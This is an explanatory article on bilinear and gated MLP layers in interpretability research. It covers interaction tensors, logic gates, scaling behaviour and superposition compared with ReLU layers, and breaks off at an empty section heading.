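# Bilinear and gated layers as analyzable replacements for elementwise nonlinearities

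## Background: layers, gates and superposition

In a neural network, a bilinear layer computes two linear maps of its input and multiplies the results entry by entry. The usual kind of layer computes one linear map and passes each entry of the result through a fixed function. The standard tools of linear algebra apply to the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of a bilinear layer, but not to those of the usual kind. For this reason, some researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, propose replacing the usual layers with bilinear ones.

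### The MLP layer and its nonlinearity

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector of numbers for each token, and updates these vectors through a series of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work at each position separately, computing new properties of the token from its current vector. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, puts about two thirds of a transformer's parameters in its MLP layers, so an account of a language model that omits them leaves out most of the model.

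An ordinary MLP layer computes P σ(Wx). The matrix W maps the input vector x to a longer vector, the function σ transforms each entry of that vector separately, and the matrix P maps the result back to the original length. Each entry of the vector that P multiplies is called a hidden unit. The baseline transformer in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) uses 768 entries for x and 3,072 for Wx.

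The function σ is an elementwise nonlinearity. The simplest in common use is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. GELU and Swish are similar but smooth. GELU(z) is z times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Swish(z) is z times sigmoid(z), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises from 0 to 1. Without a nonlinearity, the layer would reduce to the single matrix PW, and a stack of such layers would also reduce to a single matrix.

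The same function makes the weights hard to read. Take a hidden unit that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where the weight on x₁ is 1. Raising x₁ from 1 to 1.5 raises the unit's output by 0.5 if x₂ = 0, but has no effect if x₂ = 2, because x₁ − x₂ stays below zero. The effect of x₁ therefore depends on x₂, and in a real layer it depends on hundreds of other inputs. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes how ReLU units divide the input space into polytopes (regions with flat sides), with the layer acting as a different affine map (a linear map plus a constant) in each. A layer with h hidden units has up to 2ʰ patterns of active and inactive units, though some may be unreachable.

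Sharkey writes the part of an ordinary layer before the matrix P, σ(Wx), as m(x) ⊙ Wx, where ⊙ means entrywise multiplication and m(x) is a "modifier" vector. For ReLU, m(x) has a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. A simple expression for m(x) in terms of x would help explain how the layer computes its outputs, but the only general recipe is to divide σ(Wx) by Wx, which requires first applying the nonlinearity to be explained. In a bilinear layer, the modifier is a linear map of x. A hidden unit such as (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂) expands to x₁² − x₂², and the coefficients 1 and −1 are the same for every input.

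### Gated linear units

Bilinear layers belong to a family that Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, started with the gated linear unit, or GLU. A layer of this family has the form

P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)),

with two matrices W and V acting on the same input. In the original version σ is the sigmoid. Since its values lie between 0 and 1, each entry of σ(Vx) works as a gate on the matching entry of Wx: close to 0 it blocks the entry, close to 1 it lets the entry through. Shazeer's variants put other functions in the place of the sigmoid.

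| Layer | σ(z) | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| GLU | sigmoid(z) | P((Wx) ⊙ sigmoid(Vx)) |
| ReGLU | max(0, z) | P((Wx) ⊙ ReLU(Vx)) |
| GEGLU | z · Φ(z), with Φ the normal distribution function | P((Wx) ⊙ GELU(Vx)) |
| SwiGLU | z · sigmoid(z) | P((Wx) ⊙ Swish(Vx)) |
| Bilinear | z, so no function at all | P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)) |

(Shazeer applies the function to the W factor rather than the V factor, which only swaps the labels.) The description of a gate doesn't fit the bilinear layer very well, because both factors can take any value, positive or negative, and exchanging W and V doesn't change the output.

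If W = V, these layers become ordinary MLP layers with elementwise nonlinearities. The bilinear layer becomes P((Wx) ⊙ (Wx)), where the nonlinearity is the square. For the GLU the nonlinearity is Swish, and for ReGLU it is the square of ReLU.

A gated layer has three matrices where an ordinary one has two. To compare them at equal size, Shazeer cut the gated layers' hidden units by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, so that both kinds of layer had about 4.7 million weights. The gated layers mostly did better, and *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) calls one of them, SwiGLU, the most widely used variant in recent language models. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement beyond "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

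### Features, superposition and interference

Understanding a layer's weights also requires some idea of what its inputs and outputs represent. Researchers usually describe these in terms of features, which are properties of the input that a network represents as directions in its activations (the vectors it computes between input and output). In the standard example, which uses word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction represented gender.

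Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) struggled to find a satisfactory definition of "feature" in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then so do arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Restricting the term to properties people can understand would exclude those a network may have learned before anyone recognized them. Elhage and colleagues settled loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular. It is also unclear whether each feature is a single direction. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that structures of more than one dimension are prevalent in language-model activations.

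Interpretation would be fairly easy if every hidden unit (often called a neuron) stood for one feature, but such units seem to be rare in language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they become active for several unrelated features. For example, a unit in an image classifier might fire for both cats and cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that polysemanticity and superposition are distinct. Superposition may be one cause of polysemantic neurons, but it can also occur in word vectors, where individual coordinates have no special status.

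Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training a very small network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other three. When the features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a regular pentagon.

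The pentagon also shows the drawback of superposition, which is interference. An active feature causes a false signal in the readout of another. We can read out each feature by taking the dot product with its direction. If one feature is active with strength 1, its two neighbours, whose directions are 72° away, read 0.31 although they are absent, and the other two features read −0.81. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small threshold before it removes the 0.31s. But if two features that are not neighbours are active at once, each with strength 1, they both read 0.19 while the absent feature between them reads 0.62, so no threshold can remove the false reading and keep the true ones. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning seldom active, so that such collisions are uncommon.

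The number of almost-orthogonal directions in a space can grow exponentially with its dimension. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how much of the toy model carries over to real networks, but Sharkey reports the common view that MLP layers make heavy use of superposition. If that view is right, ReLU and similar functions usefully filter out interference, and a layer without an elementwise nonlinearity has to handle it in some other way.

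### Reading activations and reading weights

Most attempts to get features out of superposition use sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes the procedure. Researchers run the language model on a body of text and record the activations at some layer. They then train a second, much simpler network to rebuild each recorded vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Finally, they look at what the texts that activate each direction have in common. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained such dictionaries on a small language model with vectors of 512 entries. Each dictionary held 2,048 directions and used 30 at a time. One direction became active on "not", "never" and "wasn't".

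The method has known weaknesses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions. The model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. It is also uncertain whether fitted directions recover the model's own features or mixtures of them. This is one of six questions on which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of fifty open questions, records negative findings.

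Sparse autoencoders are a form of activation-based interpretability, which studies what a network does on a sample of data. Weight-based interpretability uses a network's parameters to try to explain what it computes, without running it on data. Pearce and colleagues argue for the weight-based approach because a dictionary of features shows which features are present, but not how the network forms them or how they affect later computation. They also argue that conclusions drawn from a sample may fail on inputs unlike those in the sample, and that those inputs are often the ones that matter for safety.

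Another of Sharkey's reasons is that the number of features in a large model might be exponential in the number of neurons, in which case nobody could list them all. He draws on an analogy from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who compares this to a programmer understanding a program by reading its code, even though the program may have exponentially many possible inputs. Similarly, understanding how a layer builds features might make it unnecessary to list them.

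But weights can mislead too. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, agrees that extracting features "isn't enough", but also raises a concern about interference weights, which are connections between features that superposition itself produces. The researchers traced influence on actual inputs instead of reading connections off the parameters, partly because of this concern. An exact description of a layer's weights would include the interference weights along with all the others.

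### Where the idea came from

The mathematics of bilinear layers is older than its use in interpretability. Mnih and Hinton (2007) built a "log-bilinear" language model in *Three New Graphical Models for Statistical Language Modelling*, but its product combines the vectors of the preceding words with the vector of the word to be predicted, whereas a bilinear layer multiplies two maps of the same input. Dauphin and colleagues wrote down that layer in 2016 and credited it to Mnih and Hinton. They used it mainly to test how much the sigmoid in their GLU contributed, and it performed better than a purely linear network but worse than the GLU. In 2020 Shazeer brought the whole family of layers into the transformer, aiming only to improve predictions. Sharkey proposed using bilinear layers for interpretability in a 2023 theoretical note, which showed that a third-order tensor (a three-way array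 of numbers) describes such a layer completely. Pearce and colleagues, including Sharkey, followed in 2024 with experiments on image classifiers and language models. This line of work is still small, and the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts three substantive works on interpretability, including the one by Pearce and colleagues. But it now extends to whole networks, and *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) studies transformers in which products also replace the nonlinear parts of attention.

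### The argument for bilinear layers

Pearce and colleagues conclude that weight-based interpretability is "viable, even for large language models". Their case rests on four premises.

1. Bilinear layers perform almost as well as the gated layers in common use. Otherwise developers would have little reason to adopt them.
2. The weights of a bilinear layer decompose exactly into simpler parts, with no approximation and no data. This is a matter of algebra.
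3. People can understand the parts. Here Pearce and colleagues are careful: they give no guarantee that each part stands for a single thing. In deeper models they also rely on sparse autoencoders to pick out which outputs to explain, which lets data back in.
4. The first three premises hold in deep, large models. When Sharkey made his proposal, the evidence on performance that he knew of stopped at about 120 million parameters, and the largest bilinear language model that Pearce and colleagues trained from scratch has 335 million.

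If all four are true, weight-based interpretability is practical, meaning a developer could build a competitive model and then explain its MLP layers from their parameters. Explaining the SwiGLU models already in use would still require training a bilinear replacement, converting the existing model by further training, or extending the analysis to layers that keep their nonlinearity.

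## How a bilinear layer becomes a tensor of pairwise interactions

### From hidden units to a single matrix

A hidden unit of a bilinear layer takes one row w of the matrix W and one row v of the matrix V, computes the dot product of each with the input, and multiplies the two results. For an input with two entries, multiplying out gives

(w·x)(v·x) = w₁v₁x₁² + w₁v₂x₁x₂ + w₂v₁x₂x₁ + w₂v₂x₂².

Every term is a product of two input entries, and its coefficient is a product of two weights. With n input entries there are n² terms, and xᵢxⱼ has the coefficient wᵢvⱼ. The matrix wvᵀ has exactly this number in row i and column j, so a shorter way to write the sum is

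(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x.

For example, the unit (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂) has w = (1, −1) and v = (1, 1), so wvᵀ has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The coefficients on x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are 1 and −1, so these terms cancel, leaving x₁² − x₂².

A layer with h hidden units has h of these matrices, and stacking them gives a three-way array whose entry for hidden unit a and inputs i and j is wₐᵢvₐⱼ. Sharkey points out that we can also slice this array by fixing the inputs i and j instead of the hidden unit. The slice is then column i of W multiplied entry by entry with column j of V, and its h numbers give the effect of that pair of inputs on each hidden unit.

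The output matrix P comes next. Each output is a weighted sum of hidden units, and a weighted sum of expressions like xᵀMx is another expression of the same kind: 3xᵀMx + 2xᵀNx = xᵀ(3M + 2N)x. So P simply mixes the matrices, and the result is the bilinear tensor B, with entries

bₖᵢⱼ = Σₐ pₖₐ wₐᵢ vₐⱼ,

where k numbers the outputs. The same step works for any direction u in the output space, such as the direction that makes a language model more likely to predict a particular word. Adding up the matrices of B with the entries of u as weights gives one matrix Q, and the output in that direction is xᵀQx. This is the interaction matrix. The hidden units no longer appear in it.

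The derivation relies on a property that *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* identifies as the appeal of polynomials. They are nonlinear in the input, but two of them can be added by adding their parameters. ReLU units don't have this property, since ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) is not the ReLU of any linear function of x. A sum of a thousand ReLU units therefore generally remains a sum of a thousand separate terms.

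B is much larger than the matrices it comes from. In the small language model of Pearce and colleagues, which has 512-entry vectors and 2,048 hidden units, W, V and P together hold about 3.1 million numbers, while B has 512³, or about 134 million. B usually doesn't need to be written out, because Q can be computed directly from W, V, P and u and has only 512 × 512 entries. Because W, V and P hold so many fewer numbers than B, the layer can produce only tensors that are sums of 2,048 products of three vectors. One could instead train the entries of B directly. A reader raised this with Logan Riggs, whose post *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (2026) describes training language models with bilinear layers. Riggs had never tried it and replied that the full tensor is much larger.

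### Removing the redundant part

Because xᵢxⱼ = xⱼxᵢ, the output depends on Qᵢⱼ and Qⱼᵢ only through their sum, so Q as derived so far holds more information than the layer uses. To remove the excess, we can split Q into a symmetric part, ½(Q + Qᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, A = ½(Q − Qᵀ). Since Aᵢⱼ = −Aⱼᵢ, the diagonal of A is zero and the off-diagonal terms of xᵀAx cancel in pairs, so xᵀAx = 0 for every x.

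Dropping A does not change the function, so from here on "interaction matrix" means the symmetric part. In the example above, the rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1) become (1, 0) and (0, −1), which correspond to x₁² − x₂². The antisymmetric part cancels only when both factors receive the same input. In Mnih and Hinton's log-bilinear model, the two vectors differ, so the antisymmetric part would affect the output.

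Symmetrising gives each function exactly one matrix, even though many choices of W and V produce the same function. We can swap W and V, reorder the hidden units (along with the columns of P), or double a row of W and halve the matching row of V without changing the output. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* shows that two bilinear layers compute the same function if and only if their symmetrised tensors are equal, and concludes that comparing layers by their weights is principled only after symmetrising.

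If two symmetric matrices define the same quadratic function, they must be equal. Let f(x) = xᵀQx with Q symmetric, and let eᵢ be the input with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Then f(eᵢ) = Qᵢᵢ and ½[f(eᵢ + eⱼ) − f(eᵢ) − f(eⱼ)] = Qᵢⱼ, so the values of f determine every entry of Q. Symmetric matrices also have real eigenvalues and orthogonal eigenvectors, which the decompositions in later sections rely on.

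### Logic gates and biases

A hidden unit with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) computes x₁x₂, the simplest interaction between two different inputs. The matrix wvᵀ has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and its symmetric part has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). The two entries of ½ add up to the coefficient of 1 on x₁x₂.

If each input is 0 or 1, this unit is an AND gate, since the product is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The resemblance is weaker on other inputs, since (−1, −1) and (10, 0.1) also give 1. A ReLU unit can compute AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but it needs the constant −1, called a bias.

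Bilinear layers can have biases too. With a bias in each factor, a hidden unit becomes

(w·x + b)(v·x + c) = (w·x)(v·x) + c(w·x) + b(v·x) + bc.

Pearce and colleagues call the three kinds of term on the right "interaction", "linear" and "constant". The two biases add a linear function of the input and a constant to the unit's output, whereas a bias in an ordinary layer only adds a constant before the nonlinearity.

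Appending a constant 1 to the input, which gives x̃ = (1, x₁, …, xₙ), turns the biases into ordinary weights on the first entry, so the same algebra applies. The interaction matrix for x̃ has one more row and one more column. Its top-left entry is the constant term, the rest of the first row and first column holds the linear coefficients (half in each), and the remaining block holds the interactions as before. For example, a NOR gate on binary inputs is (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = 1 − x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂. Its matrix has the rows (1, −½, −½), (−½, 0, ½) and (−½, ½, 0).

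Logic gates show what biases are needed for. Two binary inputs have four possible combinations, so there are sixteen possible gates. A bilinear layer without biases always outputs 0 when x = 0, so it can't compute the eight gates that output 1 when both inputs are 0. It can compute the other eight, because a square can replace a linear term when inputs are binary (0² = 0 and 1² = 1).

| Gate | Without biases | With biases, one hidden unit |
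|---|---|---|
| AND | x₁x₂ | x₁x₂ |
| x₁ AND NOT x₂ | x₁(x₁ − x₂) | x₁(1 − x₂) |
| XOR | (x₁ − x₂)² | (x₁ − x₂)² |
| OR | x₁(x₁ − x₂) + x₂², two hidden units | ½(x₁ + x₂)(3 − x₁ − x₂) |
| NOT x₁ | impossible | (1 − x₁) · 1 |
| NOR | impossible | (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) |
| NAND | impossible | ½(2 − x₁ − x₂)(1 + x₁ + x₂) |
| XNOR | impossible | (1 − x₁ − x₂)² |

With biases, one hidden unit is enough for any of the sixteen, but Pearce and colleagues report that training often fails to use this flexibility and settles on "quadratic invariances" instead of learned constants. They give no figures for how often this happens and don't explain the mechanism. Presumably they mean quadratic quantities that barely vary over the training data. For example, if all training images had roughly the same sum of squared pixel values, that sum could serve as a constant, but it would be different for an unusually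 bright image.

They did not find this to be a problem in real-world tasks, and left biases out of most experiments because doing so did not harm performance. Biases did help greatly in a toy task where a network had to decide whether an image was similar enough to a target image, because that decision requires a threshold, which is a constant.

### What happens when the input is scaled

Without biases, multiplying the input by a number a multiplies both factors by a, so

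f(ax) = a²f(x), and in particular f(−x) = f(x).

Doubling the input to a bias-free bilinear layer quadruples every output, leaving their ratios unchanged, and reversing the input's sign has no effect. The layer therefore can't compute even f(x) = x₁, and if a network represents a property and its opposite as d and −d, the layer responds to both in the same way. A transformer doesn't lose the distinction altogether, because it adds the layer's output to x instead of replacing x. Biases break both symmetries because the 1 in the lifted input stays fixed when x is scaled or its sign is reversed.

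Riggs lists scale invariance as an interpretability advantage of these models, meaning that scaling a direction in the first layer doesn't change which later components it affects or the ratios between those effects. This holds for a plain stack of bilinear layers without biases. It also holds for ReLU layers without biases, which satisfy f(ax) = af(x) for every positive a, but not for GELU or SwiGLU layers. The claim doesn't apply directly to transformers, because their layers add their output to their input. A bilinear layer that does this computes x + f(x), and scaling x by a gives ax + a²f(x), which generally points in a different direction.

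A reader of the post drew a further conclusion, about steering vectors. To steer a language model, researchers add a vector to its activations, for instance the difference between the activations for "I am very happy" and those for "I am totally neutral". The reader suggested that in a scale-invariant network a larger steering vector would act through the same pathways as a smaller one, which would make steering more predictable. Riggs agreed at first, but the reader then withdrew the claim. Steering adds αs to an existing activation vector h, and this changes the direction of the sum as well as its length. In terms of the interaction matrix,

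(h + αs)ᵀQ(h + αs) = hᵀQh + 2α hᵀQs + α² sᵀQs.

The first term stays constant as α grows, the second grows in proportion to α, and the third grows with α². Their relative sizes therefore change, and the output can change sign. For example, if the layer computes x₁x₂, with h = (3, 0) and s = (−1, 1), the output is (3 − α)α, which is 2 when α = 2 and −4 when α = 4.

A weaker version of the claim is still true. The output changes smoothly with α, whereas in a ReLU layer units switch on and off as α changes. Riggs also pointed out that the weights alone determine how the steering vector interacts with itself and with any other known direction. Computing the steering vector's interaction with a particular input also requires that input.

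### Three degrees of nonlinearity

So far the interactions have been between input coordinates, which in a language model rarely mean anything individually. Suppose instead that the input is a sum of features, x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the direction of a feature and aᵢ is how strongly it is active. Since xᵀQx multiplies out for any sum,

xᵀQx = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ dᵢᵀQdⱼ.

The number dᵢᵀQdⱼ is the interaction between two features, and it doesn't depend on which other features are present.

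Sharkey uses this to place bilinear layers on a scale with three degrees of nonlinearity, which he doesn't claim is complete. In a linear layer, each feature contributes to the output without interacting with the others. In an "additively pairwise" nonlinear layer, a feature's contribution is a sum of terms, each involving that feature and one other, or the feature and itself. In a fully nonlinear layer, a feature's contribution depends on all the others at once and can't be written as such a sum. Bilinear layers belong to the second class and ordinary MLP layers to the third. Sharkey argues that pairwise nonlinearity is much easier to understand because we can study the pairs one at a time and add up the results.

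The unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) outputs 1 if all three binary inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Testing each input alone and every pair would give only zeros, with no hint of the response to all three. This can't happen in a bilinear layer. For any quadratic function, with or without biases, the output for three active features equals the sum of the outputs for the three pairs, minus the sum of the outputs for the three single features, plus the output for no features. If those outputs are all zero, so is the output for the three features together.

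For the same reason, a single bilinear layer can't compute a three-way AND. A second layer can compute it by multiplying the first layer's AND of two inputs by a third input that the network has passed along.

### How strong is the argument against ReLU?

Sharkey argues that explaining an ordinary layer by its modifier vector m(x) is circular, because finding m(x) requires running the layer. A bilinear layer's modifier, by contrast, is linear in the input. He describes the bilinear layer's other factor as supplying "default" output features, which the modifier adjusts. He hopes that fairly small sets of modifier and default features might combine to produce a very large number of output features.

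These sets can be chosen in different ways, since a linear map doesn't single out any particular directions. Sharkey suggests looking for directions that are as statistically independent as possible over a data set, which would make the method depend on data again. He leaves it to future experiments to test whether any of this works. He also assumes that people can understand a linear map of almost any size, given enough time. If they can't, he says, interpretability would fail even for large linear regressions.

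The charge of circularity is too strong for ReLU, because finding an entry of m(x) only requires computing the dot product w·x and checking its sign. But we lack a short description of m(x) that covers all inputs. The dot product is a sum of contributions from each active feature, while the unit's on/off state generally can't be written as a sum over features or pairs of features. Whether one feature switches the unit on depends on the total contribution of all the others.

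For a single input, a ReLU layer is arguably simpler than a bilinear one. Across the region of inputs that activate the same units, the ReLU layer is a single matrix (plus constants, if there are biases). Each feature makes its own fixed contribution there, so the layer falls into Sharkey's linear class. A bilinear layer is not linear in any region unless Q is zero, in which case only terms from its biases can remain. The gradient of xᵀQx is 2Qx, which varies with the input.

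So the choice is between a very large number of linear maps and one quadratic map. The linear map that applies to a particular prompt may work well for explaining the output for that prompt. The quadratic map is more useful for making claims about all inputs, including untested ones, as weight-based interpretability aims to do.

The formula can still have many terms. If n features are active, they have n(n + 1)/2 pairwise interactions, counting each feature with itself. The dictionaries of Pearce and colleagues have 2,048 directions, of which 30 are active at a time. This gives 465 interactions for each output direction on a given input, and about 2.1 million that could occur on some input. Explaining 2,048 output features would therefore involve about 4.3 billion coefficients. Sharkey anticipates this difficulty and suggests starting with the largest coefficients of B, or breaking the tensor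 down into its most influential parts. Both suggestions help only if a small share of the interactions accounts for most of the layer's output, which depends on the weights learned in training and isn't guaranteed by the algebra.

### A formula for a one-layer transformer

Sharkey also showed how a bilinear layer fits together with attention. An existing framework described transformers without MLP layers as a sum of paths, each leading from an input token to the prediction through a fixed series of matrices. It left out MLP layers because an elementwise nonlinearity applied to a sum doesn't split into a separate term for each path. A bilinear layer can be included because it multiplies two sums, and their product expands into one term for each pair of paths.

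Let e be the embedding of the current token, meaning the vector that the model assigns to it at the start. Each attention head looks at the current and earlier positions, gives each one a weight, multiplies the vector at each position by a fixed matrix, and adds the weighted results to the current position. Let g be the total that all the heads add. The input to the MLP layer is then e + g, and its hidden units are

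(W(e + g)) ⊙ (V(e + g)) = (We) ⊙ (Ve) + (Wg) ⊙ (Ve) + (We) ⊙ (Vg) + (Wg) ⊙ (Vg).

These are the four kinds of MLP term in Sharkey's expansion:

- (We) ⊙ (Ve) contains only the current token, which enters both factors directly. For each token in the vocabulary, its effect on the prediction is fixed.
- (Wg) ⊙ (Ve) combines what the attention heads brought in, which enters through W, with the current token, which enters through V. It splits into one piece for each head and each position the head looks at. Each piece is the interaction of one attended token with the current one, multiplied by the attention weight.
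- (We) ⊙ (Vg) is the same combination with W and V exchanged. In a symmetrised tensor the two merge into one term with twice the coefficient.
- (Wg) ⊙ (Vg) combines attended tokens with each other. The two tokens may come from the same head or from different heads, and each piece carries the product of two attention weights.

The model's complete output also includes paths that bypass the MLP layer, one directly from the current token to the prediction and one through each attention head. With eight heads, the MLP layer has 1 + 8 + 8 + 64 = 81 combinations of paths, before counting positions. Sharkey left the formulas for deeper models as "lengthy exercises", and the number of terms grows quickly with depth.

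The expansion takes the attention weights as given. In an ordinary transformer, softmax computes them by exponentiating scores for pairs of tokens and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Softmax is not a polynomial, so the tensor does not include this step. Someone reading the MLP layer's weights can therefore find out what the layer would do if a head attended to a certain token, but not whether the head will attend to it. The formula also leaves out the normalisation steps that most transformers use to keep their activations at a steady scale.

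In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) extracted some of these terms from a trained model. The model was a one-layer transformer with eight attention heads, a bilinear MLP and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, trained on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories. It had no biases or normalisation, so the MLP terms can be added to the direct path without approximation.

The term that involves only the current token contributes to the model's bigrams, its predictions of the next token from the current one alone. Together with the direct path, it ranked "named", "who" and "nodded" among the strongest continuations of "girl", and "little", "the" and "young" among the tokens most likely to precede it. The MLP layer had a particularly strong effect on tokens with several sensible continuations, such as "pre", which can become "precisely", "prepare" or "prefer". It also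 gave high values to some strange bigrams. The researchers suspected noise or the limited rank of the interaction matrices, but did not determine the cause.

The terms that combine an attended token with the current one contribute to skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token A and the current token B together predict C. When C was a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest weights in one head had a verb of speaking such as "say", "shout" or "whisper" as A and a comma or colon as B, which is how reported speech usually begins. Other heads handled closing quotation marks.

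This is a clear example of reading behaviour from weights without running the model on any text. It is also an easy one, because quotation marks in these stories only open and close reported speech. With 4,096 tokens, each head has about 69 billion possible combinations of A, B and C, and a list of the top hundred covers very little of that. Pearce and colleagues acknowledged that this method makes specific interactions easy to read but the layer's overall behaviour hard to describe, and they turned to eigenvectors for a more general account.

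## Superposition in bilinear layers compared with ReLU layers

Superposition can occur in a layer in several ways. The input may contain more features than it has entries, so the layer has to read them along overlapping directions. The hidden units may represent more features than there are units, which makes individual units polysemantic. The layer may also compute more functions of overlapping features at once than it has hidden units, which researchers call computation in superposition.

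Polysemantic hidden units are the smallest problem for a bilinear layer, because the interaction matrix Q for an output direction has no entries for hidden units, and we can calculate it without knowing what any of them represents. How polysemantic a unit is is also hard to define, because different sets of units can compute the same function. For example, one unit that computes (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂) mixes two inputs, but two units that use one input each, x₁² and x₂², give the same result when the second is subtracted from the first.

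Overlap in the input is harder to remove. In the 512-dimensional model of Pearce and colleagues, a symmetric Q has 512 × 513/2 = 131,328 independent entries, while a dictionary of 2,048 features has about 2.1 million pairs, or 16 for every entry. Training therefore can't set the interactions dᵢᵀQdⱼ independently. When it gives some of them useful values, others, called interference weights, become nonzero only because the feature directions overlap.

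### Reading overlapping features with a threshold

Elhage and colleagues trained a linear network and a ReLU network on the same task to find out what the nonlinearity contributes. In both networks, a matrix D, with one column dᵢ for each feature, maps a vector a of feature strengths to a shorter vector x = Da. The linear network estimates the strengths as Dᵀx + b, and the ReLU network as ReLU(Dᵀx + b). In the training data, each strength is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance Iᵢ.

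When features are very sparse, the inputs that matter most for the loss are those with a single active feature. If its strength is 1, the ReLU network's loss, summed over the features that could be active, is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|dᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ ReLU(dᵢ·dⱼ + bⱼ)².

The first part of the loss falls as the network represents more features, and the second part measures interference between them. Without the ReLU, any nonzero dot product between two feature directions increases the second part, and representing more features than there are dimensions is never worthwhile. With the ReLU, negative dot products don't increase it, and a negative bias can keep small positive ones from increasing it too.

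When trained on 20 features with five dimensions, the linear network kept the five most important features however sparse they were, while the ReLU network stored more features as they became sparser, starting with pairs in opposite directions. In the simplest case, two features share one dimension, with directions 1 and −1. The network can recover either feature when only that one is active, but if both are active they cancel and it recovers neither.

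Later work uses the same model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes all features equally important. It distinguishes partial representation, where the network stores more features than it has dimensions but drops some, from full representation, where it keeps them all. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the ReLU as essential because it suppresses the small interference between nearly orthogonal directions.

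In this toy model, x represents features in superposition, but the hidden units do not, because there is one ReLU for each feature (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*). The model therefore shows how a layer can read superposed inputs, but not how it can use fewer hidden units than features.

Unlike a ReLU layer, a bilinear layer has no threshold. If a unit squares its input, interference of 0.1 shrinks to 0.01 but doesn't vanish, and an input of −0.8, which a ReLU would set to zero, becomes 0.64. Biases and a better choice of the weight matrices W and V can improve on the plain square. But no quadratic can be zero over a range of small inputs and still respond to large ones, because a polynomial that is zero on a whole interval is zero everywhere.

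### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon makes a good test of what a quadratic can do instead. (The example is a calculation for illustration, not a published result.) Let five features, each either absent or active with strength 1, point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with the first feature at (1, 0). A bilinear layer with biases can read the first feature with

p = (r² + 2x + 2(x² − y²))/5, where r² = x² + y².

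At an angle θ on the unit circle, p is (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5, which equals 1 at θ = 0. At 72° the two cosines are 0.309 and −0.809, and at 144° they swap, so p is 0 at the other four corners. Rotating the formula by multiples of 72° gives the readouts for the other features. When only one feature is active, its readout is therefore exactly 1 and the other four are 0.

For comparison, a ReLU reader takes the dot product of the input with the feature's direction, subtracts 0.309, applies the ReLU, and divides by 0.691 so that it also outputs 1 for its own feature.

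| Active features | Bilinear, active | Bilinear, absent | ReLU, active | ReLU, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One at half strength | 0.35 | 0.03 or −0.08 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Two neighbours | 1.37 each | 0.92 opposite, −0.52 for the other two | 1.45 each | 0 |
| Two that are not neighbours | 0.03 each | 0.48 between them, −0.08 for the other two | 0 each | 0.45 between them, 0 for the other two |

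When two neighbouring features are active, the bilinear reader gives a nearly full-strength output for a feature that is absent. The two active directions add up to a vector of length 1.62 that points directly away from the absent feature's corner, so its dot product with that feature's direction is x = −1.62. The linear term is therefore −3.24, but the quadratic terms add up to 7.85 because squaring removes the minus sign. The linear and quadratic terms cancel at the corners of the pentagon, but not at this larger distance. The ReLU reader outputs 0 because the dot product is large and negative.

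Neither reader can recover two features that aren't neighbours, and both detect the feature between them instead. The ReLU layer is still better here because it outputs 0 over a whole region of inputs, while the bilinear reader outputs 0 only on a curve. The half-strength row shows this difference, since the bilinear reader for an absent feature is exact at strengths 0 and 1 but slightly wrong in between.

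### How many features a quadratic can separate

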